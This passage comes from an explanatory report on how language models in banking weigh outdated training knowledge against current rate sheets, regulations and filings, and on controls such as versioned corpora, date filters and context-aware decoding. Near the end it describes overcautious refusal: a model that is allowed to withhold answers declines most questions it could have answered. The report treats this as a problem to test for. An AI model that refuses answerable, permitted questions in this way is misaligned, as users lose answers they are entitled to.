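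Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject documents. Her group found that outright conflicts are rare in text retrieved from real sources. They also found that models used a document more when it was direct and assertive, or newer than the claim.

### What this suggests for financial facts

None of these experiments used bank policies, rate sheets or company filings, so applying their results to finance is an inference. A recent model will probably follow a single clear, current document in its input most of the time. The risk that it won't should be highest for facts that are long-standing, often repeated and recently changed, because these probably have the largest closed-book margins. SR 11-7 has all three properties, while one bank's savings rate has only the last.

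Mixed evidence looks more dangerous than trained knowledge alone. If the search returns SR 26-2 together with an old bank policy that cites SR 11-7, the policy corresponds to the passage in Xie's experiment that agrees with the model's trained knowledge. Similarly, an assistant that answers "SR 11-7" before it searches may be less likely to accept SR 26-2 than one that searches first.

The size of a change probably matters too. A move from 4.10% to 3.60% multiplies the rate by 0.88, a smaller change than any Wu and colleagues made to their numbers, so the model should accept the new rate easily. But it should accept last spring's sheet just as easily, and a human reviewer who relies on plausibility will miss the same error.

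A model may be less likely to accept a document's value if it seems implausible. That helps when poor text extraction turns 3.60% into 360%. But it could also make the model reject a genuine change, such as a savings rate that rises from 0.05% to 4% over a few years, an 80-fold increase. A model whose training text comes mostly from the low-rate years might treat the correct document as a mistake.

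The format of financial documents could add to the problem. A rate sheet often gives the new value as a bare number in a table, and ChatGPT gave little weight to bare answers that contradicted its trained knowledge. A model might therefore favor an old web page that describes the 4.10% account in full sentences over the current sheet. The ChatGPT result comes from a 2023 model, so a firm should check whether it still holds for the model it uses.

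## Measured failures with amended rules and company filings

Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use facts that researchers altered, but some use rules and filings that really changed. Of these, the study closest to the compliance officer's question is about German statutes.

### German statutes before and after an amendment

Prior and colleagues took six German statutes, including the Commercial Code and the Income Tax Act, and looked for provisions with more than one version. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions, so they used a private website that lists when each version was in force. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote a short legal case around each change, including a date that determines which version applies. A lawyer and two senior law students checked all 697 cases and kept 312. They rejected a case if the change was only editorial, the model answer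 contained a legal error, or both versions led to the same result.

Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments made after 1 November 2024, such as the one that let the German tenant object by email. Both models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, have training cutoffs before that date. Each model answered alone, with a web search tool it could choose to use, and with each of two retrieval systems that searched only the provisions in force on the date in the question. One system compared embeddings, and the other had the model pick sections from the statute's table of contents. A separate model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, legal basis and version of the law. The table gives the share of answers with full marks.

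| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 alone | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date-filtered retrieval | 83% | 46–50% | 47–48% | 73–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date-filtered retrieval | 83–87% | 50–51% | 48–50% | 70–71% |

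The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 alone overstates its ability. Many of the cases end in a yes-or-no question, so guessing would get about half of those right. A score below half makes sense because the reviewers kept only cases in which the old rule leads to the wrong result. The model reached the right outcome 46 times but got full marks for the version only 16 times, so at least 30 of its correct outcomes came without a fully correct version of the law. The 0% for reasoning slightly understates its ability because it counts only perfect scores, and the model's average mark for reasoning was about 0.2.

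The prompt instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to reply with a set phrase if the information was insufficient. Models tested on their own received no such texts, so the prompt, taken literally, required them to refuse every question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. A bank therefore can't assume that an instruction like this will stop its assistant from answering when a search finds nothing.

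Even with retrieval, 29 to 31 of ChatGPT-5.1's answers, about a quarter, didn't get full marks for applying the right version of the rule. In some of these, the model may have followed the rule it learned in training although the amended text was in its input, which would be a knowledge conflict. But the search may also have missed the amended provision, the software may have picked the wrong date from a case that mentions several, or the grading model may have deducted marks because an answer didn't make clear which version it applied. Prior and colleagues don't separate these causes, so a quarter is at best a rough upper limit on how often the model followed its training over the amended text.

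They also removed the date filter for a subset of the questions and report a "substantial drop in accuracy", but give no figure. It is unclear, then, how much of the rise from 40% to 83% came from the filter and how much from having the statute at all.

Web search helped the older Claude model much more than it helped ChatGPT-5.1. This may be because the models decided whether to search, and a model that is confident in an outdated rule is less likely to look it up.

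The other 197 questions require an older version of the law. In one, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, while today's cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss. On questions about a single provision, date-filtered retrieval, which searches only the law from the right period, raised the share of correct outcomes from 35% to about 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 50% to 73% for ChatGPT-5.2. For DeepSeek v3.2, the share rose only from 37% to between 44% and 50%, so the choice of model still matters with date filtering.

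Web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower on cases dated before 30 October 2014 than on later ones, while the other settings showed no significant difference. Deleting old versions from a library wouldn't help either. Shah and colleagues cite research in which searches of a corpus with only current texts returned the wrong version of a provision.

Partial amendments are harder still if the model has to merge the texts itself. In a 2025 test by Prior and others, models produced an exact consolidated statute for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A bank's assistant has to do the same merging if the bank stores a loan agreement and its amendments as separate files.

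### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

In the reverse case, the model's knowledge is current and the document is outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) compiles 317 reversals of official positions: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

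Twelve models first answered the medical questions without documents. They did well on changes that were years old but worse on recent ones. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 76% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 100% to 89%, although the recent questions may simply be harder.

They then added an outdated document and counted how many of a model's correct answers became wrong. The document was a single sentence with a year, taken from a real official source. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

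| Subject | Four open models (7 to 72 billion parameters) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66–91% | 89% (74 of 83) |
| Law | 20–62% | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Software | 17–35% | 11% (2 of 18) |
| Platform policy | 41–54% | 13% (2 of 15) |

The open models' rates come from a prompt that labeled the outdated sentence "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. With a neutral label and no such instruction, the outdated sentence still overturned 30% of the correct medical answers of a small Llama model and 37% of those of a small Qwen model. Adding the instruction alone raised these rates to 66% and 75%, and adding the false label as well made no detectable difference. For banks, telling a model to follow the documents is an easy remedy for outdated trained knowledge, but in these tests it roughly doubled how often an outdated sentence overturned a correct answer.

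When six open models received the current document instead, they kept all their correct answers and corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. Ahmed and colleagues ran this comparison only on the 87 medical questions and instructed the models to follow the document. Still, the corrected answers resemble the case of a bank with an outdated model and a correct document. The correction rate is much higher than the 73–75% for the correct version in the German study, probably because a single sentence that states the answer needs no search and little interpretation.

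For 50 reversals with a clear end date, the researchers kept the old evidence the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. They measured the gap

$$G=R_{\text{valid}}-R_{\text{expired}},$$

where $R$ is the share of old answers while the evidence was valid and after it had expired. A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1. With only the dates of the source and the question, the gap was 0.12 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-70B. When the input also stated when the evidence stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table, it rose to 1.00 for Qwen and 0.94–1.00 for Llama. Smaller models reached only 0.18–0.42.

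The low scores with dates alone are partly due to missing information, since a document's age doesn't show whether it has been replaced. Adding "superseded on 17 April 2026" to a bank's copy of SR 11-7 helps a large model far more than the letter's 2011 date does.

Asking the model whether a document is outdated looks less promising, at least with small models. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. It answered 53 of the questions correctly without a document, but still gave the superseded answer to 32 of those when it was given the old document and told to follow it.

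### When the search returns both versions

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle old and current text together, using 10,000 questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Every document carried the date of its last change, and the prompt included an instruction to prefer the most current information. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly when given one current passage and two irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it answered 81% correctly, and the share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4% to 14%.

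The order of the passages also affected scores, but in opposite directions for different models. The Llama model scored 88% with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and 64%. A firm that changes models may therefore have to retest the order.

Ordinary search returned an outdated document among the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Giving newer documents more weight cut these figures to 50% and 70%, so it also removed some current documents. Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation that their outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles and therefore very similar to the current ones, but this similarity is realistic for rate sheets. A bigger reason for caution is that the models date from 2024.

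Customs tariffs resemble rate sheets more than statutes do, because they are often tables of frequently changing percentages. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents and tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some questions require a value from one named document, and others require the value in force on a given date, which the model must work out from several documents.

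With ordinary search, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 88% of the single-document questions and 67% of those about a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and 62%. When given the right documents directly, GPT-5.2 scored 75% on the date questions, so better search would solve only part of the problem. An answer with the right duty rate but the wrong effective date could score zero, so the share of answers with the right rate was probably higher than these scores.

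The same benchmark has 116 questions that begin by confidently stating the wrong version. No model answered more than 28% of these correctly, even with the right documents in its input. The wrong version was in the prompt, so these results don't establish Sobhani and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to follow a confident answer from trained knowledge over the official text. They are better evidence of how models respond when an employee pastes a paragraph from an old policy into a question.

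EvolveBench (2025) tests similar mismatches. It uses facts from Wikidata and model-written passages, so a bank learns less from it about official documents that amend one another.

### Company filings

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on financial documents covered here. Its 7,500 questions draw on 2,472 filings that 43 companies made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2020 and 2025. A third of the questions need only one passage, a third compare companies in the same sector and year, and a third follow one company over several years.

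Seventeen models received the right passages, so search errors did not cause their wrong answers. Their average accuracy was 28.8% on single passages, 14.4% across years and 10.1% across companies. Human experts scored 92%, 86% and 83%. Only complete answers counted as correct, which partly explains the low scores. The paper's abstract swaps the two drops from single-passage accuracy, which its results table gives as 14.35 percentage points across years and 18.6 across companies.

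The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 with web search scored between 43% and 44% on all three tasks. Fin-R1, a model tuned for finance, had the best score on single passages at 57% but fell to 10% across years. A bank that chose a model by its single-passage score could end up with one that does poorly across years.

On the questions about several years, using the wrong period accounted for only about 5% of errors and inventing a trend for 8%, while misunderstanding the question accounted for 35%. In one case, a model found the correct revenue shares, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years.

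When the models had to work from search results, GPT-5's best score across years was 19%, on a sample of 500 questions. Keyword search found evidence from the right year 94% of the time, compared with 75% for embeddings tuned for finance. Keyword search can match a year exactly, while embeddings represent a passage's overall meaning, of which the year is only a small part. Embeddings did better at finding passages from several companies.

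None of this measures a conflict with trained knowledge, because a model that swaps two figures from its input isn't repeating an old fact from training. The benchmark also doesn't isolate restatements, which would be the best test of the analyst's revenue question.

Period errors appear to be rarer still among agents, which search for filings and calculate results in several steps. *FinVerify* (2026) found that a wrong, outdated or unavailable period was the main fault in only 3 of 190 wrong runs (1.6%), while 32 had a wrong definition, method or interpretation. For example, an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Each run had only one main category, so some period errors may be counted in other categories, and the share also depends on how many questions involve a figure that changed. Even so, a validator who tests only for outdated answers would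 miss most of the errors financial agents make.

Trained knowledge can also influence where an agent looks. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), 26.7% of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that hadn't come up in its searches, such as sec.gov. The share was about half that for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and below 5% for every other system. These remembered addresses failed to open more often than addresses found by searching. A remembered address might also open an old page, which would be worse for a bank because nothing would signal the error.

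*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that models gave outdated figures even when they had access to live data. The causes included misreading tables and reusing figures from earlier queries. Some answers mixed data from different fiscal periods or companies.

### Applying these results to a bank

The German results apply more to regulations such as SR 26-2 than to a bank's own products. A model probably learned little about a bank's savings rates, so for those rates outdated files are likely to be a bigger risk than outdated training.

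OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the German study. Repeating its test on them unchanged would be misleading, because their training data may include the amendments that were missing from ChatGPT-5.1's. A fair repeat would need questions about amendments made after each new model's training cutoff.

There is some evidence that newer models still have this problem. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested thirteen models on software functions that change between versions. Newer generations made fewer version errors but still made some, and larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family. Supplying the documentation helped a lot, but just naming the required version didn't. GPT-5.5 also abandoned most of its correct medical answers in Ahmed and colleagues' test, even though it had more of them to begin with.

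The biggest gap is the lack of a test that isolates the conflict in a working financial system. Such a test would record the model's answer without documents, confirm that the current document reached the model, and compare the final answer with both. Ahmed and colleagues come closest, but they used one-sentence documents and no banking questions. Prior and colleagues used real statutes but didn't report, for each wrong answer, whether the model had received the right provision. Jiang and colleagues supplied the right filings but didn't first test what the models already knew. A bank can run this test on its own assistant, and it will have to rely mainly on its own results until more firms publish theirs.

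## Controls that keep answers tied to the right document

A firm can control which documents reach the model and how the model uses them. Selecting the right documents comes first, because most of the other methods make a model follow its input more closely, which helps only if the input is right.

### A corpus that keeps every version

A versioned corpus stores each version of a document with the dates on which it starts and stops applying. In the savings example, the bank's records on 5 December 2026 might look like this:

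| Rate | Applies from | Applies until | Loaded into the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.10% | 2 March 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| 3.60% | 1 September 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| 3.40% | 15 December 2026 | no end date | 4 December 2026 |

The software keeps only the versions in force on the question's as-of date. If a customer asks on 5 December for today's rate, it keeps the 3.60% sheet, but for a complaint about interest paid in June it keeps the 4.10% sheet.

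This filter is ordinary software, so it works with any model, including one that a vendor hosts. It resolves many conflicts between documents before the text reaches the model, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

Many files have no effective date, so the software needs a rule for them. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that stores facts with start and end dates, treats an undated fact as valid at all times. In a bank, an undated training handout that cites SR 11-7 would then pass every date filter. Excluding undated files avoids this but also removes current policies whose writers forgot the date. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) falls back on the day the file entered the database, which makes a 2019 loan file scanned this week look new. None of these defaults is safe for rates, fees or regulations, so somebody should probably date undated files on these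 subjects by hand.

Wrong dates can be worse than missing ones, so *post-graph-rag* discards vague expressions such as "later". Even a full date can be misread, since "04/05/2026" means 5 April in an American file and 4 May in a British one. *VersionRAG* reports that the way its date-based baseline search system handles time does not carry over to version numbers. A bank that labels its policies "4.1" and "4.2" therefore needs to record separately when each one applied.

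New rate sheets rarely mention the sheets they replace, so the software also needs a way to retire old versions. In *post-graph-rag*, a later document supersedes an earlier one on the same point, and the old entry stays in the database, marked as superseded. The operator chooses what determines the order, such as fiscal year for company filings. This would work for rate sheets if they are ordered by effective date. If they are ordered by when they were loaded, an old sheet scanned late will replace the current one.

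Late indexing causes an error that is hard to notice. Suppose the 3.60% sheet had reached the index on 3 September instead of 31 August. For two days the 4.10% sheet would have had no end date, and the filter would have treated it as current. Answers would have given the outdated rate with a correct citation to that sheet. Loading sheets before they take effect prevents this, and an alert can flag a product whose newest sheet is older than the bank's usual schedule allows.

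When an amendment changes only part of a document, each clause needs its own dates. Nam and colleagues point out that a single date for the whole document may not show whether the relevant clause applied. In the amended loan agreement, for example, only the old margin clause should get an end date. Their test also includes legacy exceptions, such as students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation rules. Banks have many customers in a similar position, such as borrowers who keep the terms of a discontinued loan. A filter that checks only today's date would remove the right document for these customers, so the records also need to show which customers each version covers.

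### Finding the as-of date

The German statute system that Prior and colleagues built uses a text pattern to find the as-of date in the question. That suits their test cases, which all contain a date. But a bank customer may give no date, several dates, or one the software has to calculate, such as "three years after I opened the account". Language models can help, but not reliably. The best accuracy that Sobhani and colleagues measured on questions with an implied date was 59.7%.

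The assistant can state the date it assumed, which is an easy safeguard to add. If the answer begins "As of 5 December 2026", a customer who was asking about next week can see that the date is wrong and ask again. For complaints and loan questions, where the date decides the outcome, the assistant should ask the customer for the date.

The date belongs in the filter rather than the search text. When Nam and colleagues added it to the search text, the results got worse.

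### Filtering and ranking

Their experiment also gives reason for caution about date filters. They generated 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, with several overlapping versions of each document. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a search places the right documents nearer the top of its first five results. Every row uses keyword search except the one in which a language model re-sorts the results, where the paper doesn't name the search method.

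| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.209 |
| Date added to the search text | 0.149 |
| Filter that removes versions by rule | 0.168 |
| Language model re-sorts the results | 0.195 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 |
| Filter that uses the true dates | 0.332 |

The rule-based filter did worse than no filter, while the filter with the true dates did best. The problem was therefore probably bad dates rather than filtering itself, because a filter with a wrong date removes the right document completely. This helps explain why date filtering worked well on German statutes, where the researchers had a source that lists when each version was in force. A bank should check the dates in its corpus before it turns on a strict filter. Even with true dates, the score was only 0.332, so finding the right clause remained difficult.

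TimelyRAG lowers a document's rank instead of removing it. For a question $Q$ and a document $d$, it calculates

$$\text{score}(Q,d)=(1-\alpha)\,S(Q,d)+\alpha\,e^{-\gamma z},$$

where $S$ is the similarity in meaning or wording, $\alpha$ is the weight on time and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance $z$ is 0 for the candidate closest to the question's date and 1 for the furthest. A version in force on that date has a gap of zero days, and any other version has a gap equal to the time to its nearest start or end date. The full method adds smaller terms for when the question and document arrived.

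This soft penalty works when dates are slightly wrong, but rate sheets need a sharper cutoff. On 5 December, the 4.10% sheet is 95 days out of date. If the search also returns a document that is ten years out of date, the sheet's $z$ is about 0.03. With $\gamma=1$ and without the smaller terms, its time score is 0.97, against 1 for the current sheet. A larger $\gamma$ would help, but a version that expired yesterday would still score almost as high as the current one. A strict filter is therefore better for rates with verified dates, and the soft penalty should be kept for files whose dates are doubtful.

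If the software takes the ten most similar passages before removing those not in force, all ten may be old rate sheets and nothing will remain. Filtering first avoids this. A system that re-sorts results also needs a large enough pool from the first search, since it can't recover a document that search missed. Increasing the pool from 10 to 50 documents raised TimelyRAG's score from 0.265 to 0.282, and increasing it further made little difference.

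Using a language model to rank the remaining passages can reintroduce a preference for new documents. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment that added invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages, and the models ranked those with later dates higher. Their own system used the six best passages only to identify provisions, then gave the model the full text of each provision. This requires more input, but it keeps the model from missing an exception or effective date in a neighboring passage.

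### Showing the source and its dates

The model should receive each passage with its title, effective date, end date and status. Large models did much better in the stale-document tests when the input stated when the evidence had stopped applying. A publication date alone is a weak signal. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds test documents for this situation, including emails and chat messages that read as current and show their age only in the date field, much like internal bank messages about rates.

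The user should see these dates as well. "3.60%, from the rate sheet in force since 1 September 2026" gives a branch employee a date to check, which a link labeled "Savings rates" doesn't. Many users won't check, so this control mostly helps find errors afterwards.

### Reading live values from a system of record

Some facts should come from a system of record rather than a document. A system of record is the database that a firm treats as authoritative for a particular fact, such as the core banking system for account balances. A balance can change several times a day, so any document that contains it is soon outdated. A live rate changes less often, but the database that calculates customers' interest is still a better source than a rate sheet. A query to the database returns one value for one product at one moment, so the software doesn't have to split a table, compare similar passages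 or decide which of several sheets is newest.

In the LSEG experiment, Mansouri and colleagues' system correctly answered 80.4% of financial questions that required several calculation steps when it had retrieved relevant data. Accuracy was 50% on the other categories. Questions that didn't state a period also caused trouble. A question about "revenue" may be clear next to a single annual report, but a database contains figures for many years. An assistant that queries a system of record therefore needs an as-of date. For account questions, it also needs the right account and the right kind of balance, because some balances include pending payments and others don't.

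The model can still contradict the database. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) defines such a conflict as a model answering the same question differently with and without outside tools, and its examples include recently updated facts. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) used 542 factual questions to measure how often this happens. They first recorded each model's closed-book answer, then gave the model a value from a tool and controlled whether that value was right.

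Four small instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters) gave the tool's value 86–93% of the time when the tool was right and their closed-book answer (the one given without the tool) was wrong. When the tool was wrong and the closed-book answer was right, they kept their own answer only 7–17% of the time. This tendency to follow the tool mostly helps a bank with a reliable database, but at least 7% of answers did not match the tool's value when it was correct, which is too many for account balances. The simplest fix is for ordinary software to insert the number into the reply, so that the model writes only the surrounding text.

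The format also mattered for some models. When the same value appeared as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, one Qwen model followed correct values 25 points less often and wrong ones 35 points less often. Three of the five models showed no clear change in how often they followed wrong values.

Failed queries are a separate risk because the model may answer with a rate from its training data. The four models declined to answer 74–99.5% of the time after a "service unavailable" error. In a follow-up test, the Qwen model declined 89% of the time after that error but 43% of the time after a timeout. A bank should test each kind of error its systems produce, or have the software send a fixed message whenever a query fails.

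### Instructions to prefer the document

Telling a model to answer only from the supplied documents takes almost no effort and can be done with any hosted model. The instruction is effective on simple conflicts, but in the stale-document tests it also made small models much more likely to adopt an outdated sentence, so it should be used after a date filter rather than instead of one.

More careful instructions also have drawbacks. When Varlamov and colleagues warned a small Llama model that the tool might be unreliable, the model kept its correct answers 13 percentage points more often when the tool returned wrong values. But it followed correct values 7 points less often and declined to answer after a tool error 61 points less often. Telling the model to judge which source was more likely correct raised the first rate by 32 points and lowered the other two by 9 and 54 points, respectively.

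Even a prompt sentence unrelated to reliability can affect how a model handles conflicting information. The standard prompt in the study said that the tool could not be called again. Without that sentence, the Llama model's rate of following correct values fell by 9.3 points, with no clear change in its resistance to wrong ones. A firm should rerun its conflict tests after any change to the prompt, however minor.

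### Training a model to follow documents

Faithfulness training adjusts a model's parameters so that it handles supplied documents better. Ma and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and the training software rewards correct answers. They argue that it isn't enough to mix examples where a document conflicts with the model's trained knowledge and examples where documents conflict with each other, because whichever kind produces the stronger learning signal dominates the parameter updates.

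The ReCon method measures the signal from each kind of question during training. If one kind falls behind, ReCon takes a question of that kind on which every attempt failed. It picks the failed attempt that was most uncertain and closest to the correct answer, finds a point where the model's uncertainty jumped, and generates new attempts from there. The table shows how much the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model overlap with the correct ones.

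| Training | Conflicts between documents | Conflicts with trained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Between documents first, then trained knowledge | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Trained knowledge first, then between documents | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Training on one kind of conflict and then the other left the model weaker on whichever came first. A bank that trains an assistant to favor documents over its trained knowledge should therefore check that it still chooses well between two rate sheets. ReCon's scores fell to 59.2 and 58.0 on a different benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on a bank's own documents.

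Training can also damage other behavior. Varlamov and colleagues trained four small models on examples of right and wrong tool values. One method improved a Gemma model, which kept its correct answers 17 points more often and followed correct tool values 5.6 points more often. With the same method, a Mistral model kept its correct answers 42 points more often, but it followed correct tool values 28 points less often and declined after tool errors 58 points less often. In 19 of the 20 combinations of a model with a prompt or training method, the model became less likely to decline when it should.

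Faithfulness training requires access to the model's parameters or a vendor that offers training as a service, and the firm has to repeat it when it changes models. It would make the most sense for a firm that runs its own open-weight model and has many verified examples.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes the scores while the model writes. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced it. The software runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without, and boosts the fragments that became more likely because of the document:

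$$\text{adjusted score}=(1+a)\times\text{score with document}-a\times\text{score without it}.$$

The weight $a$ sets how strong the push is, and at $a=0$ the model writes as it normally would. In this example, $a=0.5$ and a model whose trained knowledge is outdated receives the current document. The scores are invented, and the probabilities count only these two answers.

| Answer | With document | Without document | Adjusted score |
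|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × (−1.0) = 3.5 |
| Old | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 0.75 |

The adjustment increases the new answer's lead from 0.5 to 2.75 and its probability from about 62% to about 94%.

Now suppose the model's trained knowledge is current and the document is outdated. The scores with the document are the same as before, but without it the new answer scores 3.0 and the old one −1.0. The adjusted scores are 1.5 for the new answer and 2.75 for the old one, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 62% to 22%. The formula doesn't account for which source is right, so here it overturned an answer the model would probably have got right on its own.

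The old answer's leads without the document ($m_0$) and with it ($m_D$) show why. Its adjusted lead is

$$m_D-a\,(m_0-m_D).$$

Context-aware decoding amplifies the change that the document makes to the model's scores. In the earlier example with a short passage from SR 26-2, setting $a=0.5$ turns SR 11-7's lead of 1.0 into a lead of 0.5 for SR 26-2, which becomes the more likely answer.

Context-aware decoding helps much less with the savings question. If the model learned nothing about the bank's rates in training, $m_0$ is close to zero and the adjusted lead is about $(1+a)\,m_D$. This makes the model more likely to give whichever rate it already scored higher. If both rate sheets are in the input, it can't help the model choose the current one.

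### FIDES and the cost of pushing everywhere

Context-aware decoding applies the same push to every fragment, including words such as "the" that have nothing to do with the conflict. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) varies the push from fragment to fragment. At each step, it measures how much the document changes the model's next-fragment probabilities, how much the document changes the model's internal states, and how much the prediction changes between the model's middle and final layers. It combines the three measurements into a weight for that fragment. In one test, the weight averaged 0.84 on fragments of the answer and 0.25 on function words.

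The table compares methods on Llama 3 8B. For the conflict test, the researchers altered passages as Longpre and colleagues did and measured whether the model followed the altered text. The last column shows results on unaltered passages. AdaCAD, an earlier variant, adjusts how strongly it pushes the model toward the document based on how much the document changes the model's output, but not on each fragment's risk.

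| Method | Context-following rate, altered passages | Exact match, altered passages | Exact match, unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 70.2% | 34.5% | 74.5% |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.6% | 30.3% | 66.8% |
| AdaCAD | 84.2% | 38.1% | 72.8% |
| FIDES | 88.2% | 43.4% | 80.6% |

Context-aware decoding raised the context-following rate by 11 points but lowered exact match by 4. When there was no conflict, exact match fell by almost 8 points. This makes sense because subtracting the scores the model gives without the document penalizes an answer that the document and trained knowledge both support.

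However, the exact-match figures for altered passages are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues define the context-following rate as exact matches on questions with a passage, and exact match as the same measure over all questions. The two should be equal on a subset where every question has a passage, but the paper reports 87.65% and 42.88%. At least one definition must be incomplete. The comparison may also put context-aware decoding at a disadvantage. It ran with $a=1.5$ in the test without conflicts, while *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives 0.9 as the suggested value for conflicts.

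When half the retrieved documents were irrelevant, FIDES also lost less accuracy (5.7 points) than ordinary RAG (12.8) or context-aware decoding (14.1). On Llama 3 70B, it followed altered passages 92% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary RAG. But following an altered passage means repeating a wrong answer, and the paper acknowledges that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong evidence, so it could also repeat an old rate from an outdated rate sheet.

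Both methods roughly double the time per fragment, because the model runs twice. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary RAG took 31 milliseconds, context-aware decoding 60 and FIDES 65. The tests used short answers and older open models. A recent model that already follows clear documents nearly every time has less to gain from either method.

### Detecting and disclosing a conflict

An assistant can also tell the user that its sources disagree, but models rarely do this unprompted. Two annotators read 120 answers in which the models tested by Varlamov and colleagues had repeated a wrong value from a tool, and none of the answers mentioned the disagreement. The prompt asked for a short final answer, which probably discouraged explanations. In a separate review of 100 conflict scenarios, annotators generally preferred answers that disclosed the disagreement.

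*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that produces three readable scores. One measures whether the question and document are about the same thing, another whether their facts agree, and a third whether the model could answer without help. The software passes these scores to the model through a soft prompt, a short run of trained numbers placed before the text. In tests on generated statements about facts from Wikidata, the detector scored 84.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes missed conflicts and false alarms, compared with 71.2 for a prompt alone. On financial questions from outside its training, the full system's answers scored 52.7, compared with 44.1 for prompting.

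The readable scores can help a bank log why an answer needed review. When the third score was above 0.7, the document changed the model's answer only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when the score was below 0.3. Ye and colleagues summarize this as a rule to trust trained knowledge above 0.7. That rule is risky because a model trained on fifteen years of text about SR 11-7 would probably score high on the guidance question and keep the old answer.

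The results on resisting misleading documents are also unclear. The abstract reports a 29.3-point drop in how often such documents override the model, but the results table, where lower values are marked as better, shows a rise from 19.5 to 61.9 on one question set. The detection result is better evidence than the claim about resolving conflicts.

A firm can build a simpler detector for any hosted model. The software runs the question through the model once without documents and once with them, then compares the answers. If they differ, the assistant answers from the document and adds a note: "The policy library lists SR 26-2, in force since 17 April 2026. Older sources cite SR 11-7." This check doubles the number of model calls and will miss conflicts when both answers are outdated. The note could cause customers more confusion than it prevents, so a bank might show it to staff and only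 log it for customer questions.

The software also can't determine which of two differing answers is right without the dates in the versioned corpus. It needs those dates when two documents disagree, too. If both documents are marked as in force on the as-of date, the assistant should show both and send the question to whoever maintains the records.

### Refusing to answer

Refusal makes sense when no document in force answers the question, or when the records can't settle a conflict. It is difficult to get a model to refuse only in those cases. When Varlamov and colleagues told the small Llama model that it could withhold an answer and report the disagreement, it followed correct tool values 24% of the time, down from 88%. An assistant that behaved like this would refuse most of the questions it could have answered from the database.

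Models also differ in when they refuse to answer. On 113 questions about older German law, ChatGPT-5.2 refused once without documents but 11 to 15 times with retrieved provisions. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 times without documents and at most once with them, which is closer to what a bank wants. Some of ChatGPT-5.2's refusals may have been right, if the search missed the relevant provision.

Ordinary software can handle the clearest refusals without running the model. If the date filter leaves no document, or the query to the system of record fails, the software can send a fixed reply and pass the question to an employee. This prevents the model from filling the gap with a rate from its training data. The firm still depends on the model's judgment in harder cases, such as when a document is current but doesn't quite answer the question.

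### Choosing controls for a hosted model

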